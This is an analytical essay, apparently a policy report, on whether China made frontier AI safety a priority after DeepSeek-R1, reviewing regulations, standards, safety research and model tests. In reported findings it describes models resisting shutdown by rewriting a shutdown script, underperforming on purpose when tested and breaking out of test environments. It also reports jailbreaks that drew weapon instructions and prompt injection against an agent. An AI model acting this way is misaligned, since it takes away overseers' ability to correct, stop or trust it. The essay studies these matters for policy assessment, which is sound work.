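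Sheehan and Singer accept much of this. They write that control of political content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules and will probably remain so, but that officials are adding other concerns. Sheehan (2026) explains how they do this in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*. China has issued more than half a dozen binding AI regulations, and officials drafting new ones reuse and refine the tools of earlier ones. One such tool is the safety assessment under the 2023 rules on generative AI, which has thousands of sensitive questions and requires a model to answer at least 90 percent of them "correctly". Over the past two years, the government has extended its rules to the labelling of AI-generated content, psychological harm to users and job losses.

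A regulator that can hold back a model for a wrong answer about Taiwan could also hold one back for helping to design a pathogen. But none of the binding additions on Sheehan's list concerns biological weapons or loss of control. The Carnegie reply therefore shows that China could add frontier tests to a working system and that its advisers have thought about what to add, but it doesn't address Colville's point about what the system tested for in 2025.

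### Enforcement and its gaps

Tse also cited the removal of more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products as proof that regulators act. The removals are evidence of enforcement, but not against frontier risks, because the binding rules of early 2025 had no specific tests for those risks.

Regulators kept enforcing rules on AI after DeepSeek's success. In September 2025 the CAC published ten enforcement cases on network security, personal data and AI, including one about a safety assessment for synthetic media, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases*. MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) reports that in 2026 the CAC ran a campaign against AI abuses for the second year in a row and extended it to the poisoning of training data and the security of AI agents. This is good evidence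 against the idea that the government stopped regulating AI to help its companies grow.

Some Chinese experts nevertheless consider the rules weak in practice. In an essay that Concordia AI summarised, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, described them as fragmented, poorly implemented and unclear about who has authority. By Sheehan's account, however, when the 2023 rules took effect, some companies waited months for permission to release a model, and others gave up on generative AI altogether. Both accounts can be true, since regulators can check models strictly before public release and still coordinate poorly elsewhere.

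For frontier risks, the larger problem may be what the rules leave out. In an article in *Science*, Chinese legal scholars and staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek wrote that the rules apply to companies that offer AI services, but exempt scientific research and the open release of models. Concordia AI reports that they thought the exemptions helped innovation but wanted more caution with frontier models. Even perfect enforcement of rules for public services would do little to stop a developer from losing control of a model during internal research, or a criminal from downloading an open-weight model and stripping its safeguards.

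### The missing AI law

A general AI law could close such gaps. In its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans, the State Council said it was preparing a draft. In its May 2025 plan, it referred only to "advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI". Zhang Linghan, a law professor who led work on one of the unofficial drafts, argued that the government had kept its aim but changed its method, and would amend existing laws and issue narrow rules before attempting a comprehensive law.

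Zhang's explanation fits how China has regulated AI since 2021. But the change of wording came after DeepSeek-R1 and moved away from binding legislation. It is one of the stronger pieces of evidence against Concordia AI's claim, though nothing shows that DeepSeek caused the change.

The first result of the piecemeal method was a thin article on AI, which the legislature added to the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025. It commits the state to supporting research, data and computing power, and to improving ethics guidelines, risk monitoring and safety oversight. Concordia AI pointed out that the article creates no new duties for developers and names no specific risk. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* also notes the lack of detailed duties, but describes the article as a legal basis for later AI regulations.

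The same guide reports that AI legislation was again in the legislature's work plan for 2026 and that no official draft had appeared. In August 2026 a senior foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times. Legal scholars have addressed frontier risks in their own proposals. Zhou Hui wants the State Council to have the power to suspend the development or use of an AI system that threatens human survival, but he acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether a general law is needed.

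### How CAICT ranked loss of control

In November 2025, the think tank CAICT ranked AI risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved. Loss of control scored very high on severity but low on the other two measures, so CAICT made it a medium-to-low priority and advised long-term monitoring. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries were a medium priority. Concordia AI was surprised that CAICT did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear risks, since CAICT's president had stressed them in public.

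A low ranking for a danger that seems distant is defensible and compatible with some preparation, but it is harder to reconcile with the claim that frontier safety was a priority in 2025. CAICT's own testing also narrowed that year. It had launched a broad set of safety tests in 2024, but the results it published in 2025 covered only false statements by models and the security of coding models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

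In February 2026, CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its test categories. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these new categories.

### New work on agents and frontier risks in 2026

Much of the change in 2026 began with OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread quickly in China early in the year. The industry ministry, the national cybersecurity emergency team and the Ministry of State Security issued warnings about it. The main fears were practical. For example, hidden instructions on a web page could trick the agent into leaking its user's data.

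On 20 March TC260 set up its first working group devoted to AI safety, which Zhou Bowen chairs. A group that also handled quantum computing and other new technologies had previously done most of this work. At the first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". TC260's priorities for the year, published days later, included agents, guardrails, the grading of AI applications and human-like chatbots, but not biological misuse. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that by May the group was discussing 16 proposed national standards with representatives of more than 200 organisations.

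The CAC and other agencies also issued guidelines on agents in May. The Straits Times reports that developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk. The phrase covers an agent that misbehaves while operating, a much less serious problem than an AI that nobody can stop, though the same safeguards may help against both. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao lists agents, AI ethics and human-like AI as three subjects of new regulation in July 2026, and sees a move from broad principles to detailed operational rules.

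TC260 released the third version of its framework on 14 September 2026, under the CAC's guidance (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). The first two versions had treated loss of control as a possible future risk. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (TC260, 2026) cites behaviour that researchers and companies had already reported. Some models had disabled a shutdown script to finish a task. Others had deliberately performed worse when they detected that they were being tested, or had broken out of a test environment into real systems. The framework also says that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of this improvement escape human control.

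The same document calls innovation the "first priority" and recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test new products and make mistakes under supervision. It also lists foreign export controls among the risks to AI safety, which shows how much *anquan* can cover. Like the earlier versions, it guides later standards but does not itself bind companies.

Concordia AI reported on 10 September that China's AI regulator had raised similar concerns, about both loss of control and the biological risks of AI. An AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, differs from Concordia AI in its explanation. It says Chinese policymakers had concentrated "until now" on immediate problems such as deepfakes and child safety, and attributes the change to the hacking ability of the newest models. If that is right, the measures of 2026 came more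 from new dangers than from a priority officials had kept since before DeepSeek.

The government had also not finished the warning and emergency systems that Xi asked for in April 2025. Seventeen months later, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin was still calling for China to quickly create a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

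## Did Chinese developers and their models become safer?

By autumn 2026 Chinese officials had described frontier risks in detail but did not require developers to test for them. Researchers and companies could still act on their own. In TIME, Tse cited the growth of published safety research as evidence that researchers had done so.

### The count of safety papers

Concordia AI counts the papers that Chinese groups publish on the safety of frontier models. It found nearly 15 a month in early 2024 and more than twice as many a year later. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives later figures of about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026.

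Deciding which papers belong in such a count takes judgment. In spring 2025, Concordia AI described two new papers in its newsletter's section on technical safety. In one, researchers from China and Singapore found that jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) worked about 37 percent more often on reasoning models that handle both images and text than on the simpler models they were built on. In the other, a Beijing team searched language models for neurons associated with "core socialist values" such as patriotism and the rule of law. The second paper is real research on how models work, but it is at least as useful for controlling content as for preventing catastrophes.

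The count also doesn't show whether safety's share of Chinese research on large models grew. Suppose Chinese researchers published 1,500 papers a month on large models in early 2024, so that 15 safety papers made up 1 percent. If the total had grown to 5,700 by April 2026, that month's 57 safety papers would still be 1 percent, and the near-fourfold rise would reflect only the growth of the whole field. If the total had doubled to 3,000, safety's share would have risen to 1.9 percent.

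DeepSeek's success did not reduce the number of researchers working on safety, which rose by more than half in the ten months after June 2025. But most of these researchers work outside industry, so their choice of subject is weak evidence of what companies such as Alibaba do before releasing a model. Of the 28 key research groups that Concordia AI identified in 2026, 20 were at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about one paper in ten. EconoTimes cites Nick Corvino, who wrote in ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money".

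### What companies promised and disclosed

Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, signed the AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses (red teaming), protect data and study frontier safety. They signed a month before R1 was released, so these pledges are part of the baseline for judging later changes. The AI Industry Alliance issued a new version in July 2025, which DeepSeek did not sign. In February 2026, 13 companies signed further commitments on AI agents, according to Concordia AI.

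Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish a framework stating which risks they would consider intolerable before the Paris summit in February 2025. Zhipu had not published one when the summit opened, though several signatories from other countries also missed the deadline.

Alibaba was more open than most developers. In April 2025 it published a chapter on safety in a joint report with a standards institute under the industry ministry. Alibaba described a platform that simulates attacks on its models, a tool that generates attacks automatically, and a library of pre-approved answers to common questions. If a question has no approved answer, filters screen both the question and the model's reply. Concordia AI called this rare transparency and noted that Western companies use many of the same techniques.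 But it found that Alibaba's work mostly aimed to comply with Chinese rules and standards, and that the report did not discuss catastrophic risks.

Disclosure about individual models was rarer still. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The review found published safety results for 31 models, or 3.6 percent, and only nine had results by launch day. The total includes years when few developers anywhere published such results. Companies may also have tested models in private, but outsiders had almost no results to check.

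### Concordia AI's own tests

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025 to fill this gap. The first round covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four domains: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

Each model gets two kinds of score. The capability score measures skills that could help an attacker, such as exploiting software flaws or correcting a failed laboratory procedure. The safety score measures behavior such as how often the model refuses harmful requests and withstands jailbreaks. For loss of control, it includes honesty, because the testers reason that a model that lies may also misrepresent its abilities or intentions. The testers combine the two scores into a risk index, which rises with capability and falls with safety. A very capable model with strong safeguards can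 therefore have a lower index than a less capable model with poor ones.

In the first results, the highest index any model had reached rose over the year by 50 percent for loss of control, 38 percent for biological risks, 31 percent for cyberattacks and 17 percent for chemical risks. This measure records the worst case so far, so it can never fall. One careless release can raise it permanently, even if every other developer improves.

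The results for individual model families are more useful for comparing countries. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had low risk indices throughout. The indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and the Chinese start-up MiniMax rose early in the year, then fell for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. Models were generally becoming more capable, so the falls probably reflect better safeguards. They are some of the best evidence that Chinese models became safer in 2025. However, biological risk rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan models. Loss-of-control risk also rose sharply for an American family, xAI's Grok, so the results did not divide simply by country.

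Safeguards were poor across much of the industry. In one test, 35 percent of the models refused fewer than half of the harmful biology questions. In another, which used 31 kinds of jailbreak, only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100, so no Chinese family did.

In its report on the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. One plausible reason is that developers have spent years teaching models to refuse requests, partly because Chinese regulators require it for political subjects. Teaching a model not to deceive users or resist shutdown is a different and less familiar problem.

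Version 2.0 of the platform followed in July 2026, and in August Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Comparing this increase with the 2025 percentages would be a mistake because the new version may measure different things. The increase also doesn't mean that developers had become more careless, since greater capability alone can raise an index.

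Most of the platform's tests are standard benchmarks, and a high score on questions about pathogens doesn't prove that a model could help someone build a weapon. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test.

### The work with Shanghai AI Lab

The framework that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab in 2025 sets thresholds instead of ranking models. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a "red line" marks an unacceptable danger. A model below both is in the green zone, where routine monitoring is enough. In the yellow zone, its developer should strengthen safeguards and restrict its use. In the red zone, development or release should stop.

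Shanghai AI Lab then tested recent Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including self-replication, deception, collusion between AI systems and the more familiar weapons risks. It placed every model in the green or yellow zone. In a later round in 2026, its researchers found that reasoning models had become markedly better at persuasion and manipulation. They also found that 1 to 5 percent bad training data was enough to make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects.

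Jack Clark of Anthropic took the 2025 tests as a sign that Chinese and Western researchers worry about much the same things and get similar results. His reading of the research is fair, and content control does not easily explain the choice of subjects. But a red line in a voluntary framework stops a release only if the developer decides to obey it.

### Colville's test of the models themselves

In late 2025, Alex Colville wrote about the subject again for the China Media Project, this time naming Concordia AI. Colville was responding to a *Nature* article that called China the world leader in AI governance. Colville argued that outsiders should measure China's rules and promises, "amplified by well-connected groups" such as Concordia AI, against observable safety failures.

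Colville used simple tests to get instructions from DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max for making illegal drugs, explosives and a biological weapon. OpenAI had blocked the same method long before, and it closed the testers' accounts after a single attempt. DeepSeek's technical papers reported that jailbreaks succeeded on its model up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. The company said that a separate "risk control system" dealt with the problem, but Colville had run the tests on DeepSeek's website, where that system was presumably active. He asked why a country so committed to regulating AI was behind the lightly regulated United States on something so basic.

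Colville argued that growth and national strategy take precedence when they conflict with safety. Provincial governments had ignored environmental rules in the 1990s and 2000s to meet growth targets, and he expected the same to happen with the State Council's target for AI adoption. His main example was open-weight models. Chinese companies and industry bodies knew that criminals could misuse them, but any real fix would make the models less accessible, and in November 2025 Xi promised other countries more cooperation on open source. Colville also quoted an official commentary on TC260's second framework that listed "international trust" as one of the framework's purposes, to help Chinese AI expand abroad.

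A handful of successful prompts can't show how often a model fails. R1 was also released in January 2025, too early for the government's actions that year to have influenced its training. Qwen3-Max came out months later and is better evidence. But Concordia AI's first results broadly match Colville's, since only the GPT and Claude families consistently withstood jailbreaks. Concordia AI and its critic hardly disagree about the state of Chinese models in 2025.

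### Official Chinese tests and a foreign scorecard

In late 2025, CAICT similarly found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against people seeking help with cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI.

In early 2026, CAICT tested AI agents that run on users' own devices. Concordia AI reports that these agents rarely produced harmful content, but that many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. They did better on content, which China's binding rules have covered since 2023, than on actions, which those rules barely cover. *ChinAI #351* (Ding, 2026) notes that CAICT invites companies to register for its assessments, so the sample may make the industry look safer than it is. CAICT has also usually withheld the names of the models, so customers can't use the results to choose a safer one.

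The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, grades companies rather than models. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside reviewers assessed nine companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, on 37 indicators. They relied mostly on public documents and a survey of the companies, so a company that tests carefully but publishes little will do badly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and the French company Mistral did not answer the survey. The weakest category across the whole industry, not just among Chinese companies, was existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very capable systems.

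### The changes of autumn 2026

Chinese companies began to disclose and restrict more in the second half of 2026. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, lists several examples:

- **Tencent** published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with independent tests for frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company.
- **Moonshot** reduced the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro.
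- **Zhipu** carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages.
- **Alibaba** added safeguards to its new flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed.

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI for an outside assessment. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that the two sides agreed the fee in advance and that DeepSeek could not review or veto the findings. Those protections are sensible, though a firm that hopes for more such work still has a reason to be tactful.

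The testers found that V4 Pro 0813 was much safer than the version it replaced, and that its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas they examined. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It did better than human experts on some biology tests.

Its defences were weaker. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External guardrails, an extra layer around the model, recovered 18 to 47 points. In shutdown tests, the model rewrote the script that would have switched it off in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. Concordia AI advises caution about the shutdown figures because the model often recognised that it was being tested.

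The gap between the two conditions is the most important result for an open-weight model, because DeepSeek can put guardrails around its own service but not around downloaded copies. China's rules on AI services don't cover downloaded copies either. China introduced new export controls on AI in October 2026, but Concordia AI did not expect them to end open-weight releases.

### Do unsafe models refute a claim about policy?

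Concordia AI's claim is about the government's priorities, and a government can care about a danger for years before its rules change any product. The behavior of 2025 models is therefore not enough to refute the claim. CAICT's results on agents even suggest that Chinese regulation works where it is binding. Developers had to pass strict tests on content, and harmful content became rare, but their safeguards were poor on biological weapons and malicious tasks, where no test was required.

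But this defence also creates a problem for Concordia AI. If regulators can change how models behave when they insist on it, then they chose not to require frontier tests, and the longer the tests were missing, the harder it became to explain this as delay. Loss of control is hard to measure, but it is not hard to check whether a model refuses requests about weapons. TC260 had warned developers about biological and chemical misuse in February 2024, yet the compulsory assessments still did not cover such misuse when Colville ran his tests almost two years later.

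The improvements of autumn 2026 are equally weak evidence about policy. No binding rule required Tencent to publish its tests or Moonshot to limit its model's hacking skills. Thorbecke attributes the change partly to debate abroad about existential risk and partly to growing pressure at home, where officials had announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI. Those plans gave companies a reason to prepare, but the companies also sell to foreign customers, who may ask for the same evidence whatever Beijing decides.
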